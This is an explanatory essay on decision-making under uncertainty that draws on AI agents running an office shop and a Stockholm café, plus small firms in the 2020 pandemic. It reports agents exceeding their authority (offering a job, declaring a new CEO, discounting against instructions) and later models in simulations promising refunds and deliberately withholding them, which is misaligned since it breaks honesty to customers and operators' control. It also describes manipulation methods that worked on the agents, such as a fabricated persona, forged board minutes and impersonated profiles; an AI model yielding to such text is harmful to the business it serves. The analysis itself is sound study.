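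The improvement took time. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of several companies, with total sales above $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. By December, loss-making weeks at Anthropic's sites had become rare.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a supervisor, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, demanded a say in every financial decision and banned margins below 50 percent. In one message, it reported $2,649.20 of revenue towards a $15,000 target but miscalculated the gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up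 revenue too. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money in spite of the CEO.

Both agents ran on the same model. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space that the shopkeeper would describe a customer's difficult situation, the CEO would allow an exception, and after enough messages the two held the same view. On some nights they wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence".

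A second check is worth much less when it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose the shopkeeper wrongly accepts 20 percent of dishonest requests. If a supervisor had the same error rate but made its mistakes independently, only 4 percent of dishonest requests would get past both. If whatever persuades the shopkeeper also persuades the supervisor, the figure stays at 20 percent, even though the owner is paying for a second model.

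The two agents nearly made a bad contract when an engineer asked them to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. Their draft covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen or collect it if the price had fallen. At $2 a pound, the shop would have owed $540. The draft set no limit on the shop's loss and included no payment for taking the risk, and an engineer who expected onion prices to rise would have had the most reason to propose the deal.

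A colleague then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and the CEO cancelled the plan. Anthropic describes the act as a ban on contracts of this kind. The U.S. Code's *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* (2024) is narrower. It covers onion contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", so a private deal on Slack may fall outside it. Either way, the agents made an ordinary error, because they had researched onion suppliers online and could have researched the law the same way.

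In other episodes, the shopkeeper agent acted on what people told it. During a vote on the CEO's name, someone claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one suggestion. The agent accepted this and then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, so the people overseeing the project had to take back control. It also offered a security job to someone who had reported shoplifting, at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

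### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to people outside the company. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes the agent's three weeks in the paper's newsroom, which it began with a balance of $1,000. The first version used Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve its purchases. While only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, the agent refused to order a PlayStation 5 or cigarettes.

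Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, used more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another journalist cited a fake company rule and demanded that the agent stop charging, so it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Human approval did not prevent those purchases, perhaps because the approver belonged to the newsroom testing the shop.

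After a week Anthropic replaced this version with one that used Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent. It could place orders of up to $80 each without approval. This limit capped the loss from each mistake but not the total, since twelve $80 orders would have cost $960. For a while the new version refused discounts and special requests. Long then came back with a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended the CEO's powers and all for-profit sales.

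The shopkeeper warned the CEO that the minutes looked fabricated. The CEO told it to accept nothing until one of four named colleagues had confirmed the meeting. After more discussion, the CEO accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again. The agents had recognised the fraud and chosen a sensible way to check it, but they could still change the prices before anyone had confirmed the meeting.

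### Why past messages are a poor guide

An agent might try to handle doubtful messages by estimating how many are false. Suppose an office shop has 200 customers, and in an ordinary month 20 of them say the agent promised $10 off. Past records show that 19 in 20 such claims are true. Honouring a false claim costs $10, and refusing a true one costs $15 in lost business. If *q* is the share of false claims, honouring them all costs an average of 10*q* dollars per claim and refusing them all costs 15(1 − *q*), so the agent should honour them whenever *q* is below 0.6. With *q* at 0.05, honouring them all costs $10 a month and refusing them all costs $285.

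Customers then notice that they can get $10 by writing one sentence on Slack, and 100 more of them make false claims. Now 101 of the 120 claims are false, *q* is 0.84, and honouring them all costs $1,010. If the agent switches to refusing, it loses $285 a month on its honest customers, and the false claims dwindle because they no longer earn anything. A few months later the recent records show mostly honest claims again, and the same calculation favours honouring them.

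*q* depends on what the agent does, so neither more data nor a cautious range around 0.05 taken from the same quiet months would solve this. The agent has to compare policies by how people will behave under each one. Suppose it can check a claim against a record of its promises for 50 cents. In the quiet month this costs $10, the same as trusting everyone, so the agent would see no reason to check based on past messages. With 120 claims, checking costs $60 instead of $1,010, and most of the 100 would probably not have written, since a false claim would earn them nothing.

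Maxmin, the worst-case rule, is easier to defend here than it was for the unfamiliar soft drink, because some customers are looking for the agent's weak points. If all 181 customers without a promise claimed one, honouring every claim would cost $1,810, refusing every claim $285 and checking every claim $100. An agent following maxmin would therefore check every claim. If it couldn't check, it would refuse them all, which would mean treating 19 honest customers as cheats.

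Part of this uncertainty was deep. An agent could foresee false discount claims, but hardly anyone would have listed the Soviet vending machine as a scenario. Customers can also keep trying, and Andon Labs saw several attempts to fool its agents on most days at every site. If an agent had a 99 percent chance of resisting each manipulative message, independently of the others, it would have only about a 24 percent chance of resisting 140 in a row.

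### What a fixed procedure can do

A good procedure protects the shop whether or not the customer is honest. With payment links, the agent could have looked up the price of the Scottish soft drink, asked the customer to pay and ordered once the money arrived. If the offer was a joke, the shop would have lost nothing. An agent that judges offers by how plausible they sound may turn down odd ones, some of which are the most profitable.

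Looking up the cost before quoting a price would also have prevented most of the tungsten losses. Anthropic found that when it made the agent check prices and delivery times first, the agent quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A strict rule would hurt some honest customers, though, because anyone promised a discount that the agent forgot to record would lose it.

An agent can check identity only if its software can tell people apart. Andon Labs' Slack connection originally showed its agents only display names. Someone copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and got an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could not have detected the impersonation from the name. The order failed only because a human still had to complete every purchase.

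How a shop enforces a procedure matters as much as what the procedure requires. The CEO was right to demand confirmation of the board meeting, but the demand existed only as text in a conversation, and later messages overturned it. A checkout that releases nothing until the money has arrived would apply the same rule even after 140 messages.

People will also look for gaps in the procedure. In another deployment that Andon Labs describes, an agent offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked to buy a thousand of these. The agent agreed, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the $50,000 of credit he was buying. A rule requiring payment first would not have stopped this if credit counted as payment.

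### Helpful models or missing tools

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because it trained its models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It had already suggested this after the first phase, but at the time it also blamed many of the failures on poor instructions and tools.

Missing tools fully explain the MacBook case. They also explain the tungsten losses fairly well, since the agent could not easily see what it had paid for its stock. They do not explain the forged board minutes, because the agents had identified the fraud and still gave in. Andon Labs also found its agents giving discounts after explicit instructions not to. Missing tools do not explain this either, since reminding the agents about profit, a goal they already had, often brought them back on track.

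Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that training matters. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which leading models increasingly gave in to sustained misleading pressure, and further training made them more robust and more open to valid corrections. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compared a general-purpose agent with one trained on sales conversations in a field trial with online shoppers. The general-purpose agent made three unauthorized offers and the trained one made none, though three offers are limited evidence.

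Excessive helpfulness does not obviously explain the invented colleague or the blue blazer. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the newsroom collapse happened because the context window had filled up and the model lost track of its goals and rules. Long's 140 messages would have helped fill the context window as well as putting pressure on the model, so her success fits both explanations.

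Newer models seem to give in less often. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space in 2026 that with the latest Sonnet model, the shopkeeper quoted sensible prices more often and needed the CEO less. Lichtenberg reports that when Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent that year, one of them used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, and the agent rejected it. That was a single letter, though, whereas Long spent hours trying to persuade her agent. A less obliging model may still be dishonest. In Andon Labs' simulations, later Claude models promised refunds and deliberately never paid them.

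The shop's results cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the management structure in overlapping steps. It says there was no clean break between the phases. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even with the old agent. In the newsroom, the model, the supervisor and the spending rules changed at once. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would have separated some of these effects, but each version would have needed new customers, because people who had already beaten one agent would know what to try on the next.

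## The Stockholm café: how much to order when demand is unknown

At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent named Mona has to buy bread before it knows how many customers will come. Unsold bread goes stale, but the café can't sell sandwiches without bread. The agent in Anthropic's office struggled to work out whom to believe, whereas Mona's customers have nothing to gain by misleading it about demand.

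### The first weeks

Andon Labs rented the premises and gave the agent the lease and some money. The agent's short instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if needed, according to the Associated Press story *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). The agent, then running on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread. It also created the menu and hired two people after phone interviews, as Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes.

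The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, PYMNTS reports. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* reports an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day early on, which would mean they spent an average of about 39 to 63 kronor ($4 to $7) each.

The agent also made two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The coffee deal was a sensible response to unknown demand because the café had the money whether or not anyone used the codes. At about $3.17 a cup, it would lose money only if a coffee cost more than that to make.

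The agent's purchasing was much worse. In the first week of stocking up, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to a post by Andon Labs that Willison (2026) quotes. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put the cans on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them, along with 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and four first-aid kits.

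The agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in those two weeks and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. It also sent a disposables supplier ten orders within 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery fees.

### One order, unknown demand

Economists call the bread decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. The seller may buy too few and have to turn customers away, or buy too many and be left with worthless papers by evening.

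Suppose a sandwich sells for $10, its ingredients cost $7, and anything unsold goes in the bin. One more sandwich costs the café $7 for certain and brings in $10 only if somebody wants it. It is worth making if the chance of selling it is above 7 in 10. The agent should therefore keep adding sandwiches until the probability that demand will fall short of the order reaches 3 in 10. In general, the best order is the demand level whose cumulative probability equals

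(price − cost) / price.

If the agent thinks that any demand from 20 to 60 is equally likely, it should order 32 sandwiches, which is three tenths of the way up that range. This is below the average demand of 40 because a wasted sandwich costs $7 and a missed sale only $3. For a drink that sells for $10 and costs $2 to make, with the same range of demand, the fraction would be 0.8 and the best order would be 52.

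| Sandwiches ordered | Average profit |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 20 | $60 |
| 32 | $78 |
| 40 | $70 |
| 60 | −$20 |

Ordering the average instead of the best quantity, 32, loses the agent only $8 a day. If the agent misses the wholesaler's deadline, it loses the whole $78, even if it calculated the order correctly, unless it pays extra for an emergency delivery. On these figures, ordering on time matters about ten times as much as ordering exactly the right amount.

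If goods keep, so that an unsold unit is still worth *v* tomorrow, the fraction becomes (price − cost) / (price − *v*). A product with the sandwich's price and cost that was still worth $6.50 the next day would have a fraction of 0.86 instead of 0.3, so the agent should stock it generously. Buying 6,000 napkins therefore looks less foolish. At two napkins per customer and 50 to 80 customers a day, they would last between five and nine weeks. They took up space and tied up cash in a small café, but they didn't spoil.

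### When the agent knows only an average and a spread

The newsvendor rule requires a full probability distribution of demand, which a new café doesn't have. After a few weeks, an agent might have a rough average and some idea of how much demand varies from day to day. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf worked out how much to order with only those two figures. His rule applies maxmin to average profit. For each possible order, the agent calculates the lowest average profit that any pattern of demand with that average and spread could produce, then chooses the order for which this lowest profit is highest.

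Let *m* be the average demand, *s* the spread (the standard deviation) and *a* the cost divided by the price. Scarf's order is

*m* + (*s*/2)(1 − 2*a*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)),

unless *a*(1 + *s*²/*m*²) is greater than 1, in which case the order is zero.

For the sandwich, *a* is 0.7. With an average of 40 and a spread of 20, the test gives 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875, so the agent should order something. The formula gives 40 − 8.7, or about 31 sandwiches. With a spread of 30, the test gives 0.7 × 1.5625 = 1.09, and the agent should order none.

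| Spread of demand | Scarf's order | Average profit in the worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | $74 |
| 20 | 31 | $28 |
| 26 | 29 | $1 |
| 27 | 0 | $0 |
| 30 | 0 | $0 |

The order falls gradually from 36 to 29, then drops to zero between a spread of 26 and one of 27, although the information has barely changed. This happens because the profit the café can count on, shown in the right-hand column, shrinks steadily to zero as the spread grows. Beyond that point, ordering about 29 sandwiches guarantees slightly less than ordering none, so the rule switches to ordering none.

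Scarf's rule leads to an order of zero here because it guards against an unusual pattern of demand. With an average of 40 and a spread of 30, the worst case for a modest order is that nobody wants a sandwich on 36 percent of days and 62 or 63 people want one on all the others. Each sandwich ordered then sells on only 64 percent of days, so it brings in $6.40 on average and costs $7. If demand were closer to a bell curve with the same average and spread, an order of 24 would earn about $28 a day, which an agent following the rule would give up.

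A little more knowledge makes the jump less extreme. If the agent is sure that at least ten people will want a sandwich every day, it can order ten and earn $30 whatever happens. Under the rule, it would then order ten instead of none. So if an agent's cautious calculation leads it to stop ordering, it should check whether the scenario behind that result could really happen in its café.

Caution can also mean ordering more. For the $10 drink that costs $2 to make, *a* is 0.2, and with the same average of 40 and spread of 30, Scarf's rule gives an order of about 62. The order is larger because running out loses $8 of profit per missed sale, while each unsold drink loses only $2.

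### The new model and the missing buns

By June, Andon Labs had switched the café's agent from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, believed the company wanted to see how differently the new model would manage the business. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) relies mainly on him for its account of how the agent's behaviour changed. Under Gemini, the agent had been relaxed and slow to press the staff. Under GPT-5.5, it checked stock down to the box, and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

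The visiting columnist asked for a cinnamon bun, but the agent hadn't ordered any. Most of the menu was unavailable. A screen on the wall showed that the café had 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left of the 300,000 it had held in mid-March. That starting sum is about $28,000, more than the roughly $21,000 in the Associated Press story, and neither account explains the difference. The balance had fallen by another 715 kronor before lunch that day. At 715 kronor a day, the money would have run out in under four weeks.

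An agent following something like Scarf's rule could have moved from large orders to none in this way as its estimate of demand became less reliable. But nothing in the reports shows that the café's agent made such a calculation, and simpler explanations also fit. The columnist assumed that it had forgotten the buns. It may also have been saving the last of its cash, which would have been prudent because a shop that can't pay for its next delivery has to close. Its written reasoning from the days when it ordered nothing could help to show which explanation is right.

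The change of model can't explain everything either. Gemini started with a full budget and an empty storeroom. By the time Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, the account was nearly empty, the storeroom had 3,000 gloves in it, and the café's novelty was wearing off. A fair comparison would have needed two similar cafés, or switching between the models every few weeks.

The agent made two good smaller decisions in this period. Grzelczak wanted a proper sandwich fridge, but the agent looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate, which put less money into a café that might not last. When Grzelczak pointed out that sandwiches made in advance were going bad before anyone bought them, the agent agreed to stop making them ahead.

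Making sandwiches to order shrinks the newsvendor problem. Suppose the café sells an average of about ten avocado toasts and ten ham sandwiches a day, each with a standard deviation of 5, and demand for one doesn't affect demand for the other. If the staff make both in advance, they have to guess demand for each. If they wait for orders, the agent only has to guess the total amount of bread needed. That total averages 20, and its standard deviation is about 7 rather than 10, because a slow day for toast is often a normal day for ham. The staff can also use leftover ingredients the next morning.

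### What sold-out shelves hide

The newsvendor rule and Scarf's rule both treat each order as if it were the last. A café orders again the next day, so today's order also affects what the agent will know tomorrow.

Small orders slow down learning, and an agent that treats sales as demand can draw badly wrong conclusions from them. Suppose demand for sandwiches is 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, so the average is 20, and the agent first orders 20. On the busiest days it still sells only 20, so its average sales are 16.7 and it concludes that 17 is enough. With 17 on the shelf, average sales fall to 14.7, so it orders 15, then 13, then 12, and settles at 11. Each order seems to match the sales records. The café now turns customers away on two days out of three, and the agent can't tell unless the baristas mention it or the till records when the last sandwich was sold.

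An agent that can reorder every day can test demand cheaply. Suppose it knows that demand is either 10 or 40 sandwiches a day, considers both equally likely, and is planning the next 30 days with the same $10 price and $7 cost. If it has to commit to one quantity for the whole month, it should order 10 a day and earn $900. If it can reorder daily, it can instead order 11 on the first day. If one is left over, demand is 10, and the agent loses $7 on the unsold sandwich and orders 10 a day from then on. If all 11 sell, demand is 40, and it can order 40 a day for the rest of the month. The month's profit is $893 if demand is 10 and $3,513 if demand is 40, an average of $2,203.

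The eleventh sandwich has only an even chance of selling, below the seven in ten that the one-shot rule requires, but it is worth buying for what the agent learns from it. Martin Lariviere and Evan Porteus analysed this problem in 1999 for a seller who can't see the customers it loses, and found that such a seller should often stock more than its current beliefs justify, to learn about demand sooner. Real demand is noisier than two fixed numbers, so a café would need weeks of slightly generous orders instead of a single day. Even a very cautious owner might accept that, since the test in the example risked only the price of one sandwich's ingredients.

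Frequent small orders add delivery fees, which came to $106 at the café. Daily orders make sense for bread, because it spoils and demand for it is uncertain. Bin bags and paper cups will all get used eventually, so the agent learns very little by splitting an order for them into ten deliveries.

Tuutti's figure for November, fewer than ten purchases on most days, is less than a fifth of Qahwa World's lower estimate for April. The novelty had probably faded. Some regulars may also have stopped coming after finding most of the menu missing, in which case the agent's own orders had helped reduce the demand it was trying to estimate. Ordering even less on quiet days would make this problem worse, but if customers have lost interest, the agent would end up throwing away most of a full restock. It can't tell from sales records which is happening while the shelves are half empty. Offering the full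 menu for a week, with advance notice to customers, would be a reasonable test, and the agent could estimate the cost beforehand.

### Which losses came from unknown demand

The surplus bread in the opening weeks is the clearest loss from real uncertainty. The agent had no sales history, and the crowds drawn by the publicity were a poor guide to ordinary trade, so demand on any given morning was ambiguous. The uncertainty about how long people would keep coming to see a café run by AI was deeper, because there were hardly any comparable businesses to learn from. Some of the spoiled tomatoes and ready-made sandwiches were also losses from uncertainty, though the agent could have ordered less once it saw them going bad.

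Ordering the eggs was an ordinary error, because no level of demand would have made them useful and the agent could have asked the baristas what equipment the kitchen had. Canned tomatoes were the wrong solution to a real waste problem, since smaller deliveries of fresh ones would have reduced it without changing the sandwich. With a daily reminder and a list of open orders, the agent would also have avoided most of the missed deadlines and the ten orders in 48 hours.

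Some of these mistakes continued with the new model. Nextgov/FCW also mentions a booking for 150 people that the agent never told the staff about, and a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery for which the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes, but doesn't say which model the agent was using at the time.

The gloves are harder to explain. The agent may have forgotten its earlier orders, or it may have bought in bulk on purpose, since 3,000 gloves might last a busy kitchen for months.

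Some of the agent's mistakes burdened its suppliers. When it wanted to cancel or change an order, it often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a human should stay involved in outgoing actions that affect others. The business also has a commercial reason to involve a human. An order that the agent can cancel by email is partly reversible, which is valuable when demand is uncertain, but a supplier who has dealt with too many emergencies may stop allowing changes.

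This food waste does not explain the café's position in November. If customers still spent what they had in April, ten purchases a day would bring in roughly $40 to $70, and the bill for running the model often used up that much before the café had paid for ingredients, rent or wages. At that scale, even a perfect bread order could save only a few dollars, less than a long deliberation about it would cost. A few lines of ordinary software could place a standing order before each deadline, leaving the model to handle unusual days and the larger question of why so few people were coming in.

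### How language models order stock

People consistently order too close to the average demand in the newsvendor problem. In an experiment that Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon published in 2000, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, with an average of about 150, and the price was 12. When the cost was 3, the best order was 225, but people ordered about 177 on average. When the cost was 9, the best order was 75, but they ordered about 134.

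Language models have shown the same bias. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model on repeated rounds of the problem. The models ordered too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones. They also moved their orders towards the most recent demand more than people do. GPT-4's orders were furthest from the best quantity and GPT-4o's were close to it, although GPT-4 was supposed to be the more sophisticated model. The biases remained even when the researchers gave the models the correct formula. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tested models on a wider range of restocking tasks, also found human-like biases, which varied in strength between models.

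Following recent demand is a mistake in these experiments because the model already has the distribution, and yesterday's sales don't help predict today's. In a new café the same habit is partly sensible, since yesterday's sales are some of the only evidence the agent has. It does harm when the agent treats every busy or quiet day as a trend and, for example, orders forty loaves after a sunny Saturday. The sandwich example also suggests that ordering too close to average demand would cost a café little, at most $8 a day out of $78.

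These tests used older models and told them their costs and deadline. Newer models do well in a longer simulation that includes finding suppliers and remembering past orders. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200. The café's agent had to discover for itself that the kitchen had no stove, and a newsvendor test that included that kind of mistake would better measure what went wrong in Stockholm.

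## Small firms in the 2020 pandemic: hedging across scenarios

Shopkeepers in March 2020 couldn't run a small test of demand, as the Stockholm café's agent could have done by putting one extra sandwich on the shelf. Governments were ordering businesses to close because of COVID-19, and nobody had reliable odds for how long the closures would last, whether customers would come back or what help would arrive. These human owners remembered last week's orders and knew what was in the storeroom, so their troubles show how deep uncertainty affects a small business even without the agents' memory lapses.

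### What owners expected

*The impact of COVID-19 on small business outcomes and expectations* (Bartik, Bertrand and colleagues, 2020) surveyed more than 5,800 small US businesses between March 28 and April 4, 2020. By then 43 percent had temporarily closed, and employment across the sample was 39 percent below its January level. Owners rated the fall in demand as the largest disruption, at 79 on a 100-point scale, compared with 57 for worries about employees' health and 35 for supply problems.

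Owners in the survey gave the date on which they thought the disruption was most likely to end. About a fifth expected it to be over by the end of May, another 30 percent by the start of July, and the rest later. The average guess was about 15 weeks, with a standard deviation of nearly 11. Half rated their confidence in their answer at 5 or lower out of 10.

Their prospects depended heavily on that date. The researchers asked randomly chosen groups of owners how likely they were to be operating in December if the disruption lasted one, four or six months. The expected survival rate was 72 percent for one month, 47 percent for four and 39 percent for six. For restaurants, the rates were 74, 29 and 19 percent.

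The sample probably overrepresents closed firms. Everyone in it belonged to Alignable, an online network for small businesses, and had chosen to answer a long questionnaire. When the researchers phoned 400 active members, 42 percent of those who had taken the survey said they were open, compared with 56 percent of those who had not.

Small firms faced deep uncertainty in the 2020 pandemic. A restaurant owner had no comparable past closures from which to estimate probabilities, could not predict how months at home would change people's habits, and had to weigh the staff's wages against the firm's survival. More research would not have told the owner when the closure would end.

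### Cash and survival

Owners could find out exactly how much cash they had, and most had little. In the survey, the median firm with monthly expenses above $10,000 had enough cash to cover about two weeks of expenses. Three quarters of all firms had enough for two months or less.

Bank records show a similar pattern. The JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm, measures "cash buffer days", the number of days a firm's balance would cover its average outgoings if no money came in. Its *Cash is King* put the median at 27 days, using the 2015 transactions of 597,000 firms. Its *Small business cash liquidity in 25 metro areas*, which also used pre-pandemic data, found that half of the firms had fewer than 15. The latest median, from JPMorganChase's *Small business snapshot* (2026), is 17.6 days for 2025, across 2.1 million firms. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but all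 three medians are under a month.

A firm with 15 days of cash and no income would have had to cut its spending by about 86 percent to last the 15 weeks that the average owner expected, which largely explains the layoffs. Holding so little cash may still have been reasonable, because money in the bank earns a shop less than money spent on stock that sells, and shocks on this scale are rare.

Owners also seem to have seen running out of cash as the main danger. Before they read about any aid, they put their chance of being open in December at about 62 percent. Those who then read about a loan at 4 percent interest, which they would have to repay in full, raised their estimate to 81 percent. Those who read about a loan that the government would largely forgive raised it to 85 percent. A repayable loan gives a firm more time but doesn't make it richer, yet it raised owners' estimates nearly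 as much as the forgivable loan did.

Fewer firms closed than owners had feared. JPMorganChase's *Small businesses in times of distress* (2025) followed firms that had been active in 2019. Some 7.5 percent closed in 2020 and 5.5 percent in 2021, whereas earlier research suggested that about 9 percent of firms of that age would close in a normal year. The rate rose to 10.1 percent in 2022, after government support had ended, which suggests that the aid had postponed some closures. By the end of 2024, 68 percent of the firms were still in business. The survivors had held more cash in 2019 than the group as a whole, but a large balance can also be a sign that a business was already doing well.

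Fairlie, Fossen and colleagues (2022), in *Were Small Businesses More Likely to Permanently Close in the Pandemic?*, found that closure rates rose much more among small businesses than among large ones in the first two quarters of the pandemic, but that small businesses rebounded more strongly in the third.

*Relative Productivity and SME Closure During COVID-19* (Pandit and Stratton, 2026) examines 9,040 small and medium-sized firms in 20 European countries. Firms that received government support were 20 percentage points less likely to close than similar firms that did not. Part of that gap may exist because firms that closed early had less time to apply. Firms that had launched a new or improved product in the three years before the pandemic were 3.3 percentage points less likely to close. Already having a loan or credit line made no clear difference, which is surprising if cash was the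 main problem. The closure count includes firms that the researchers could not contact, so some of them may still have been operating.

These studies show how small a loss a typical firm can absorb, and the size of that loss largely determines whether the firm should hedge. None of them compares firms that hedged with firms that didn't.

### Splitting an order between two suppliers

Suppose a firm needs 100 units of a product that it sells at $10 each. Supplier A charges $6 a unit, wants the money in advance and may fail to deliver. Supplier B charges $7 and is reliable. If the firm buys a share *x* from A and the rest from B, its profit in dollars is 300 + 100*x* if A delivers and 300 − 900*x* if A fails.

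| Units from A | Profit if A delivers | Profit if A fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 | $300 | $100 |
| 10 | $310 | $210 | $90 |
| 55 | $355 | −$195 | $495 |
| 100 | $400 | −$600 | $900 |

If *p* is the chance that A fails, the expected profit is 300 + 100*x*(1 − 10*p*). When *p* is below 10 percent, every extra unit from A raises the expected profit, so the firm should buy only from A. Above 10 percent, it should buy only from B. A firm that knows the odds and can easily afford the loss has no reason to split the order.

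The threat of ruin changes this even when the odds are known. A firm that can survive a loss of $200 needs 300 − 900*x* to stay above −200, so it can buy at most about 56 percent from A, or 55 whole units. In general, a firm that can survive a loss of *c* dollars can buy a share of up to (300 + *c*)/900 from A. The limit is a third when *c* is zero, and disappears when *c* reaches $600. A firm with two weeks of cash therefore has to pay for reliability where a firm with a large reserve could risk using the cheap supplier.

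The limit matters more when the agent makes this choice every month. Suppose A has a 5 percent chance of failing each month, independently of other months, and the owner withdraws the profits, so the firm can never survive a loss of more than $200. Buying everything from A has an expected profit of $350 a month, against $327.50 for buying 55 units, so an agent that maximised each month's expected profit would buy everything from A. But A has about a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year, and the first failure would bankrupt the firm.

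A firm may also want to hedge because each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before. One common way to model this is to treat equal percentage changes in the firm's funds as equally important, so that losing half is as bad as doubling is good. If *c* is now everything the firm has, the best share from A is

*x* = (300 + *c*)(1 − 10*p*) / 900,

up to a maximum of 1. With $200 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the firm should buy 28 units from A. With $1,000 it should buy 72. The formula is the ruin limit multiplied by 1 − 10*p*, so the order from A shrinks smoothly to nothing as the chance of failure approaches 10 percent, and does not jump from one supplier to the other.

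Ambiguity does not always justify splitting the order. Suppose the agent knows only that A's chance of failing is between 2 and 25 percent. Under minimax regret it would order 10 units from A, but under maxmin expected utility it would order none, because B is safe and each unit from A lowers expected profit if the chance of failure is 25 percent. Under the second rule, hedging helps only when the options fail in different circumstances, as umbrellas and sun hats do.

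A hedge also has to fit the shock that occurs. A second supplier would not have helped a restaurant that had no diners, and in the spring of 2020 owners rated the loss of demand as more than twice as disruptive as supply problems. A restaurant could have hedged better by having a way to sell to people at home. Pandit and Stratton found that firms with a website were 1.9 percentage points less likely to close, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

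### Running one plan through many scenarios

The owner of a shop in March 2020 had several plans to choose from, and the result of each depended on several unknowns at once. This made the choice harder to calculate than one between two suppliers with two possible outcomes. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, is meant for such problems. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

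The analyst starts by listing the possible plans, the unknowns that could affect them, the measures of success, and how these are related. For example, a shop has $20,000 in cash. Each month it pays $6,000 in wages and $2,000 in rent and other fixed bills, and it normally makes $9,000 from sales after paying for the goods. It can stay open with all its staff, or it can close, stop paying wages and spend $4,000 on reopening later. The unknowns are how long the disruption will last and how far sales will fall. Success means cash never drops below zero.

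Next, a computer runs every plan through every scenario. Each of the 120 scenarios combines a disruption of one to twelve months with sales at zero to 90 percent of normal, in steps of ten percentage points.

The analyst then looks for the conditions under which each plan fails. Staying open works for a year if sales hold at 80 percent of normal, five months if they halve, and two months if they fall to zero. Closing at once works for up to eight months, whatever happens to sales. Knowing these limits is more useful to an owner than knowing the average profit, because it narrows a vague worry about the pandemic to whether sales will fall by more than about a quarter and whether the disruption will last beyond the autumn.

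The last step is to revise the plans and run them again. The shop could stay open for one week, then close if sales are at 60 percent of normal or less. That plan still fails in long disruptions, so the owner might ask the landlord and other creditors to halve the fixed bills.

| Plan | Scenarios survived, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Stay open with all staff | 61 |
| Close at once | 80 |
| Stay open for a week, then decide | 84 |
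| The same, with fixed bills halved | 120 |

The landlord may refuse, and the next round of the analysis should include that possibility. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle that repeats until the decision makers settle on a plan.

The counts depend on which scenarios the owner lists, so they are not probabilities. If the owner had listed disruptions of up to two years, the firm would still have survived 80 scenarios by closing at once, but there would have been 240 in total. The rule of equal odds had the same weakness in the stocking example. Lempert and colleagues deal with it by bringing in probabilities only at the end. They first find the scenarios in which a promising plan fails, then calculate how likely those scenarios would have to be for a different plan to be better. The 10 percent threshold for supplier A is an example. An owner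 who can't say whether A's chance of failing is 2 or 7 percent may still be confident that it is below 10.

A reliable forecast of the end date would have helped the shop more than any number of runs, but half of the owners in the survey had little confidence in their own forecasts. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive, and that the method should yield better decisions rather than better forecasts.

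### Plans that name their own triggers

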